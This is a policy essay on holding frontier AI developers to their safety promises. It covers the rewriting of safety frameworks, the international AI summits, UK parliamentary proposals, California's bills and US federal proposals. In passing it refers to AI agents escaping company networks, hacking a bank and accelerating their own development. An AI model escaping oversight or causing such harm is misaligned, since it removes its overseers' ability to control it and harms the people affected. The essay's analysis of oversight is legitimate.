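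Both schemes are too new to have proved much. A government can follow their progress without seeing any secrets by asking each company every quarter how many evaluators it has admitted, which requests for access it refused, how many passages it asked evaluators to remove, and who paid the evaluators. Payment matters because the Future of Life Institute found that developers' money limited the independence of some external testing. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

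### When a company rewrites its promise

A company can change its own safety framework. Anthropic published one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge. Under the third version, it would only consider a pause, and the decision would depend partly on its competitors.

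Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute replied that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each developer relaxes its rules whenever a competitor has weaker ones, they can all end up with the weakest rules. The institute recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge.

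Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would have gained little time, since several companies were close behind it. But competition was already expected in 2023, when the company made the promise. A pledge to pause is most needed when rivals are close, and the new version no longer binds the company in that situation. To its credit, Anthropic changed the text openly, which allowed critics to object. A company that kept the pledge in place and quietly ignored it would have looked better in any study of public documents.

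Other developers have moved in the same direction. According to the institute, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backed away from its own. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The commitments make no exception for competition, but they let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could claim to have complied by setting them high enough.

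Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said that they would support a pause if other leading companies stopped at the same time, in more than one country and on terms that everyone could verify, but none has offered to pause first. The institute notes that the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. A government could ask each company to answer these three questions in writing, then compare the answers to see how far apart the companies are.

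Governments can also make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks unnoticed. They could ask for 60 days' notice of any change, with the old and new wording side by side and the reasons for the change. They could also ask that a model stay under the version in force when its training began. An official should save a copy of each version when it appears, because companies often remove old documents from their websites, and investigators need to know which version applied on the day of an incident.

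### Do promises bring law closer or delay it?

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to law. Companies had begun publishing them before any law required it, and by the end of 2025 California, New York and the EU's code of practice all called for them. Legislators could point to the existing frameworks, which made it difficult to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. But these laws leave much of the content to the developer. If a company is legally required to follow its own framework, it can make compliance easier by rewriting the framework.

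The American federal record is less encouraging. The 2023 commitments were meant to fill the gap until regulation arrived, but more than three years later Congress has passed no comparable law. The commitments also outlasted President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The promises did not necessarily cause the delay, since Congress had no consensus on AI legislation, and fears about investment and China would have existed without them. Still, a signing ceremony gives ministers something to announce, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing.

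The text of the 2026 accord quoted by The Western Journal leaves room for its steps to become law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Codifying the current text would achieve little, because a company could comply with a short audit and an unpublished report. The text would first need details such as a deadline, a minimum level of access for the auditor and a right for the auditor to publish.

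*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and related technologies, from sentencing software to nuclear inspection. Rost calls the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories the weakest institutional design of the six, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems. A government with nothing stronger in place has little reason to refuse a promise, even a poor one. To limit how long the promise delays legislation, it can set an expiry date and announce at the signing that, if the companies have not published verified results by then, ministers will introduce a bill requiring them to do so.

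## Carrying the questions to international summits

Companies made several of their voluntary promises at international summits or in the weeks before them. A government acting alone can write to a developer and set a deadline, but at a summit the company also faces other governments that want the same answer. However, the host chooses the subject, and between 2023 and early 2026 the hosts of the main series of AI summits asked developers less and less about preventing a catastrophe and more about investment and access.

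### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak announced the first summit soon after his Downing Street meeting with the chief executives of three AI companies. According to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers by the Swiss communications and foreign ministries, he wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its safety risks. That narrow scope suited the three companies, which knew more about frontier AI than any government.

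The executives who attended included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nick Clegg of Meta. The developers had published their safety policies beforehand at Britain's request. On the second day, several developers and a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and many developers were slow to act on it.

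The EU and all 28 countries present, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to identify risks of shared concern and to each develop their own policies based on those risks. The declaration required no concessions from them, which helps to explain why they all signed.

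Apart from the testing institutes that Britain and the United States announced around it, the summit's most durable product is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley from a group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Officials can cite the report's account of the evidence, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a danger as a fringe worry. But the scientists cannot compel developers to share unpublished results, and the United States withheld its support from the second edition.

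### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, which added innovation and inclusivity to the original aim of safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a separate statement. China joined neither. The ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. UVEK and EDA describe Seoul as more modest than the Bletchley and Paris summits and say it drew much less attention. Yet it produced the only promise in the series that addressed catastrophic risk and set both a specific action and a deadline, so the attention a summit receives is a poor guide to what it achieves.

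### Paris, February 2025

President Macron called his summit the AI Action Summit and chaired it with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. Macron wanted to use AI in the public interest and to present France as a centre of technology. He announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, and the European Commission presented a €200 billion investment plan.

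The companies had come to Bletchley to answer questions about danger, but they attended the Paris summit mainly as potential investors. Sundar Pichai of Google told the audience in Paris that "the biggest risk is missing out". The deadline for the Seoul frameworks coincided with the summit, but the final statement only noted the earlier commitments and did not name the companies that had missed the deadline. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

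Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the Paris summit statement. It covered access to AI, market concentration, jobs and the environment, but addressed safety only in general terms. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry, whereas the British government complained that the text did too little about global governance and national security. The summit's lasting results were mostly institutions for spreading AI, such as Current AI, a foundation with a $400 million endowment for public datasets and open-source tools.

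### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host the series, and Modi's government organised the AI Impact Summit around "People, Planet and Progress". One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the rest with subjects such as economic growth, science and access to computing power. More than 20 heads of state or government attended, along with Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Demis Hassabis.

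The executives met government leaders at a round table on investment, research and the use of AI. Leading developers also made new voluntary commitments to share anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Both are useful, and the language testing has some bearing on catastrophic risk, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has barely tested. But neither commitment required a company to disclose anything about loss of control. Critics complained that the programme treated companies as the equals of governments and gave civil society no comparable place.

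More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, a list of principles and voluntary initiatives. The United States and China both signed, though the United States had refused to in Paris a year earlier. They probably agreed because the declaration committed them to so little.

| Summit | What the host wanted from companies | Agreement on catastrophic risk | Missing signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
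| Bletchley Park | Published safety policies and access for testers | The risk exists, and countries will study it | None of those present |
| Seoul | Safety frameworks by the next summit | Work on thresholds for severe risk | China |
| Paris | Investment and public-interest projects | General language only | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi | Investment, usage data and tests in more languages | Voluntary initiatives only | Neither the United States nor China |

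### Why the subject changed

The main obstacle to carrying questions from one summit to the next is the change of host. No rule governs who holds the next summit. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA describe an informal arrangement in which the previous, current and next hosts consult one another, and the current host has a large say in who follows. Nobody therefore has the job of carrying a question forward, and each government spends its own money on its own priorities. The Swiss papers are unusually frank about those priorities because officials wrote them for colleagues. They give five reasons for holding a summit in Geneva, none of which is preventing a catastrophe: to show off Swiss AI, to act as a bridge between rival powers, to strengthen the city as a seat of international organisations, to promote AI that respects human rights and humanitarian law, and to encourage Swiss firms to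 use AI.

American politics only partly explains why the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, because the move began before Donald Trump took office. The Seoul hosts had widened the agenda eight months before his inauguration, and France had planned most of the Paris summit by the time he took office, three weeks before it began. His administration's hostility to regulation explains the American refusal to sign in Paris, and Washington's new position made it harder for later hosts to return to catastrophic risk.

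Demands from poorer countries influenced the New Delhi summit more than the Paris one. UVEK and EDA note that few representatives of developing countries attended the first three summits, though India was the main exception. A government whose researchers cannot get enough computing power has good reason to treat access as the urgent problem. Participation has since grown quickly. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* reported that several thousand people from over 170 countries came to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026.

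Some people suspect that politicians grew tired of warnings and repeated meetings about a hypothetical danger, since nothing resembling the predicted disasters had happened by early 2025. Voters had not tired of the subject. Pew's measure of Americans' concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. Fatigue among leaders is plausible but hard to separate from the lack of any recent incident to discuss, and their interest revived within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

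### Catastrophic risk returns in 2026

The revival took place mostly outside the summit series. In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*).

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and, according to the Associated Press, said AI could be a risk to all. Anthropic's Jack Clark had addressed the council in July 2023, but this time the heads of two leading developers came in person. The council is an attractive audience because the United States and China are permanent members and its resolutions can bind states. But it is an unlikely source of rules because either country can veto them. A briefing is also a poor way to obtain facts, since no member can demand a document afterwards. Amodei had published his proposals for pacing AI eleven days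 earlier, so the session let him present a company's agenda to the governments that would have to carry it out.

Two days later, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Reuters reported that Beijing had said it valued Washington's use of the other term. No federal law requires an American developer to report an escaped agent to Washington, so what the United States can share through the channel will depend on what companies choose to disclose and what victims happen to notice.

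Smaller countries have connected catastrophic risk with their own demands. At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework within a year that includes independent examination of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* quotes the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, who wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She also wants her government to buy only systems that it can switch off, so a company that wants the contract would have to answer a customer's question about loss of control.

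Guterres's appeal has no funding and no known support from the United States or China. His term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it.

Andy Burnham intends to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year at the head of the G20, and wants the members to sign the "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so its membership suits this purpose better than that of a conference limited to willing countries. But it works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham could weaken the compact until Trump accepts it, or go ahead without the United States, where most frontier developers are based. If he goes ahead without it, the other members could still impose conditions on companies that sell to them, as Mottley proposes.

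### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit in the original series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before Burnham's. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, settled its direction on 12 August 2026. Its announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying this out. Her background may help, since CERN is a rare case of rival countries running a difficult technical project together.

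On 2 October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of every group in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. They argued that being a good host was not enough. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, they asked for results that others could verify rather than non-binding declarations of intent.

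cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards would depend on a model's capabilities and effects. The motions would also have the government support an international network for independent evaluation and verification.

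The Federal Council has said it is ready to accept these motions, without giving reasons. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the council had rejected a separate motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern. The National Council votes on the cross-party motions next, and the smaller chamber must also approve them before they bind the government. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped write them, claimed in a column for Inside IT that ministers had become keen on the idea after some hesitation.

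The minister responsible, Albert Rösti, has sounded less ambitious. He told an industry meeting in Bern that the goal was a joint declaration, which governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. Blick also reported that he thinks companies should largely set their own standards for trustworthy AI, because too much regulation could stifle innovation or drive firms away from Switzerland. A declaration could contain minimum standards, so his position does not strictly contradict the motions. But if companies write the standards and governments endorse them, the Geneva summit will produce another version of the promises that developers have already made and revised.

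### The price of a summit

Cost has shaped plans for the Geneva summit from the start. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs. Its communications and foreign affairs departments (UVEK and EDA) estimated that Britain spent about 43 million on the Bletchley summit. Switzerland will mainly invite ministers because security and protocol for heads of government would add several million francs. The officials accepted that leaders would attract more attention, but thought the difference would be smaller in a country without a powerful president.

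A draft budget from December 2025 set aside 85,000 francs for meetings of the working groups that prepare the summit's substance, and 375,000 for lunches and coffee. The first figure understates spending on preparation, because the budget left out the salaries of the civil servants who do much of it. Even so, minimum standards for dangerous models would need months of technical negotiation, so the parliamentarians' request for more resources is reasonable.

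Outside sponsors will pay part of the cost. By December 2025, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised the ministries 2.5 million francs. The ministries' sponsorship offer gave anyone who paid at least 250,000 francs a speaker's place in a session of the official programme and two seats at a dinner for senior executives. In August the government declared that contributions would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Selling a speaker's place in the official programme is hard to reconcile with that declaration, unless the government has since changed the offer. The ministries first looked for sponsors with a connection to Switzerland, which would not necessarily exclude frontier developers, since several have offices in Zurich.

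Businesses have also contributed ideas for the summit. digitalswitzerland's *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), which a business association prepared with the federal communications office and the consultancy Accenture, describes itself as a contribution to the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that participants in a more varied round table recommended concrete tools that would remain useful after the summit. Standard tests for dangerous capabilities and a common form for reporting incidents would fit that description.

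### What a host has to settle beforehand

Governments rarely settle difficult issues during a two-day summit, so the host can usually collect only what it has already negotiated. Governments got more from companies at Bletchley and Seoul than at Paris because officials had asked for specific documents in advance or set a deadline for them.

Switzerland should first decide whom to invite. Chief executives went to New Delhi, where they could meet more than 20 national leaders, but they may send policy staff to a meeting of ministers, as they did to the hearings in London and New York. Switzerland needs the people who decide whether a model is ready for release, whether or not they are well known, and it can ask for them by role. It should also invite the leading Chinese developers. Most of them never signed the Seoul commitments, and a neutral host may have a better chance than Britain or the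 United States of getting them to attend alongside their American competitors.

The invitation can make attendance conditional on written answers. It might read:

> We invite your company to a closed session on extreme risks on 21 June 2027. Please send the executive who approves the release of your most capable models. By 1 May, please publish a list of your existing safety commitments and state which you have kept. Please also tell us when your staff began using your newest model and when outside testers finished examining it. We will publish the names of the companies that accept, decline or do not reply. In December 2027 an independent body will report on any promise you make in Geneva.

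A company could still refuse, and Switzerland has no frontier AI law to threaten it with. The invitation would at least let ministers spend the session on gaps in the answers. Since attending is worth something to a developer, the host should impose the condition before it issues badges.

The last line is the hardest to deliver because no such body exists. The next host may have other interests, since the United Arab Emirates was a large investor in the French data centres announced in Paris. Austria has proposed an independent AI centre under the UN in Vienna, which already houses the International Atomic Energy Agency. OTS's *Kugler* (2026), a statement from a governing party, presents the centre as a way for smaller states to help shape the rules. The centre could eventually become the missing body, but governments would first have to agree on its powers and budget. Andrey's model is the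 committee in Basel where banking supervisors negotiate standards. Those standards have no legal force in a country until it adopts them, but the supervisors who write them already have powers over banks at home. Most countries have no equivalent supervisor for AI.

For 2027, it would be quicker to use a group that is already working. Governments could ask Bengio's team to add a chapter to the next *International AI Safety Report* that lists every company promise from the summits and the public evidence on whether the company kept it. The testing institutes could supply results where developers have given them access. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could also agree in writing before June to open the 2028 summit with that chapter. Burnham would also have a first set of answers by then, and could bring the unanswered questions to the G20 in November.

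## Turning the answers into law

Companies can drop the promises they make at summits unless a legislature makes them binding. A company's answer usually has to go through five steps to become law. A witness admits something on the record, a committee describes the gap it exposes, somebody proposes a power to close the gap, a legislator writes that power into a bill, and the legislature votes. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has got as far as proposing powers. Members of Congress have introduced bills, but Congress has passed none. California has gone through all five steps twice, because its governor vetoed the first bill.

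### Britain: from a hearing to ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November 2026, four weeks after it questioned the companies. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, and an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. As the Society for Computers & Law describes it, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

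One practical reason to keep the two bodies apart is that developers might show AISI less if its scientists could halt a product. They show it a good deal now because it cannot punish them. Britain separates its air accident investigators from its aviation regulator for a similar reason.

Most of the committee's main requests correspond to something it heard from witnesses, and several also have an older source.

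| Evidence to the committee | What the committee wants | Earlier version of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cat Little of the Cabinet Office said the regime was voluntary for the moment | A legal right of access to models | A Commons committee complained about access in May 2024 |
| Henry de Zoete said AISI could not stop a release | A regulator that can pause, delay, prohibit or suspend | The Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 |
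| Developers said they would not release unsafe models, but each used its own threshold | Limits set by ministers, and independent checks of safety claims | Seoul summit plans for common thresholds, 2024 |
| OpenAI said it had trained a model that failed its safety tests | Controls on training and in-house use | Academic proposals from 2024 |
| OpenAI accepted compulsory incident reporting | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | California's SB 1047, 2024 |
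| Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels for whistleblowers | SB 1047 again |

The committee had other evidence, so these matches do not prove that the testimony produced the recommendations, and the last column suggests that much of it did not. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the next government name any developer that had refused AISI access before release and publish the developer's reasons. In January 2026 ministers were still declining to say which models AISI had received. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) had already described a path from compulsory risk assessments before training to "release gates", where a regulator decides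 whether a high-risk model may go on sale.

The business committee had also included several of these measures in its questions before any witness spoke, so the hearing probably affected the details more than the choice of measures. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they could not always switch off a model hosted by another company, and the report recommends stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. Near-miss reporting would also improve on the American state laws by covering an agent caught just before it left the company's network.

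The plan's weakest point is its reach. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it could pause training only at companies that train in Britain or choose to comply. The economic case is also uncertain. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people must trust AI for this to happen. The argument is plausible, but the figure is an upper estimate for AI as a whole and does not measure what a safety law would add.

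### The British government's response

As of early December, the government does not seem to have replied formally. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a reply is due around 18 January 2027. The nearest thing to a statement of policy is a letter of 23 September, in which Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". To explain the government's approach, he enclosed a newspaper article he had written.

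LBC's account of Andy Burnham's session with the Liaison Committee on 30 November mentions no bill. Two of his proposed guardrails, prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers, match the business committee's proposals. But Burnham proposed them for an international agreement, while the committee wants them in British law and warned ministers not to let international negotiations delay domestic safeguards. It asked the government to publish its G20 objectives, with named ministers and milestones, within three months. Some of that work has started. AISI is due to propose international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

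The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a bill covering every sector, with a single AI regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the committee's recommended bans extend to developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest in a line of private members' bills on AI. Such bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer suggested that members of both Houses examine a draft AI bill together before ministers introduce it, as they had with the Communications Act 2003. That would let companies and their critics debate specific clauses, but it would add months to a process that has produced no bill in the two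 years since Labour promised one.

### California: a veto, then a weaker law

California's first attempt began in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that took an exceptional amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

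Anthropic's letters changed SB 1047 more than any hearing did. In July 2024 the company told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and objected to officials enforcing particular precautions before any harm occurred. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Anthropic then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

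OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed to SB 1047. Jason Kwon wrote for OpenAI that Congress should make such rules and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill did not require a licence.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. Wiener included much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

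The second bill required less of companies. It had no shutdown requirement, and legislators removed a clause that would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's, and the law allows this to a limited extent for incident reports. It is hard to tell how much the companies' objections weakened the law and how much the veto did, because Wiener needed the governor's signature regardless of the companies' views.

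New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text close to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. The legislature enacted those changes in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315. Both states used the compromise that California's governor had accepted as their model, including its narrow definition of an incident.

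Even a modest law can have less effect than it appears to. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the scaling policy it uses "for real". A state that wants to see the policy a company actually follows could require it to file every safety policy that governs the same models and explain any differences.

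### Congress after the midterms

After three years of White House meetings and congressional hearings, Congress has not passed a general federal law on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress has been divided ever since over preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state law.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would put duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the influence of the California, New York and Illinois laws in these duties. Ted Lieu and the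 other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue".

In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the newsletter amuseonx, the bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits of whether they follow them. It would also require those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, including for models used in-house. Voluntary frameworks and the state laws mostly leave that judgement to the company. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the bill. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants government reviewers to judge the frameworks instead.

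Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and it leaked in the autumn. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the bill in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the bill's override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to revise that part. Amodei went further in a later essay.

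| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The federal government, through emergency restrictions where catastrophe is imminent, with later review | Overrides some state law, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's draft, autumn 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request and with an independent evaluator's assessment | Overrides some state law, including on test disclosure and incident reports |
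| Amodei's essay, 30 November 2026 | The federal government, after independent testing | States could mostly go further |

Two other proposals lie at opposite ends of the debate. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles that rely partly on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praises the use of these standards because they are usually voluntary.

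The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. WPXI surveyed the proposals in December and found no clear consensus on which could become law. Members have not decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Donald Trump could veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republican votes. In an Annenberg poll cited by Hendrix, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, which gives supporters some hope.

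Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. But the topics he listed from it were children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a bill built around them could pass without addressing loss of control.

### The essays of 30 November

Amodei published the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the day Burnham spoke to MPs. He offered five elements for a federal law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists:

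1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it in-house.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it judges unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor.
5. Companies meet compulsory safety thresholds before they advance further.

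The fourth is the most original. If every model has to wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, a company can complete at most about four such generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would hardly slow a company that takes nine months over each model, but it would hold back one whose AI could design a successor in two weeks. It would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

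Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, confirming an earlier press report of a delay for safety work. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he described a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Amodei wants to control the speed of development, while Altman and Brockman would also limit how capable AI eventually becomes. But a legislator could not enforce that limit without deciding which people to compare a model with and having a way to measure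 it against them. In September OpenAI had asked for independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, which would be easier to draft.

Both companies have given legislators reasons to doubt them. Brockman was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay but said Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which contained none of the essay's strong measures. Cimino had already said that some of the ideas were too new to write into legislation. That is a fair explanation for leaving out the waiting period but a poor one for leaving out independent testing, which governments have discussed with the company since 2023.

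Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a more basic objection. They argued that scientists can't yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The same criticism applies to the regulator that British MPs want. It applies less to a waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to judge the model.

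### The case against new powers

Trump and his allies argue that restrictions would let China take the lead. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, makes a narrower case. He supports laws against letting AI run its own development without practical human control, but he worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, an old practice in the field, and that the country will lose economic growth and security as a result. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to a company where AI already does much of the research. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Sceptics pointed to the heavy redactions in METR's public report and to Anthropic's fast-growing supply of computing power.

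Amodei wants to deal with China by restricting what it can buy. He and OpenAI support three bills, which cover tracking exported chips, selling chipmaking equipment, and halting sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Legislators are negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. The first law to follow this autumn's warnings may therefore restrict Chinese buyers without placing new limits on American developers.

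Others fear that regulation will protect the companies it is supposed to control. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) warn in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* that without start-ups, large incumbents will control the market. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs start-ups and so has its own interest in the matter. The revenue thresholds in the current bills partly answer the objection, since a new company would have few obligations until it was large. The newsletter amuseonx identifies a harder problem. If only three firms are licensed to assess models and an appointment takes nine months, the wait can amount to a ban. A company with Anthropic's revenue could survive it more easily than a challenger that had just crossed the threshold.

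Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* focuses more on how the government could abuse its power. A president who can shut down a dangerous model can also shut down one whose answers he dislikes. The Commerce Department's unexplained suspension of two Anthropic models in June makes that risk hard to dismiss. Cato wants a clear threshold of harm and a judge to hear each case. A court hearing is a good safeguard when a model is waiting for release, but it may be too slow when an agent has already escaped control. A law could let officials act at once and require them to justify the order to a judge within a few days.

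### Did the questions cause the laws?

Questioning developers is not enough to produce a law, nor is it always necessary. British ministers have questioned developers more persistently than almost anyone since 2023, but Britain has no frontier AI law. In the EU, the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so legislators could quickly add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

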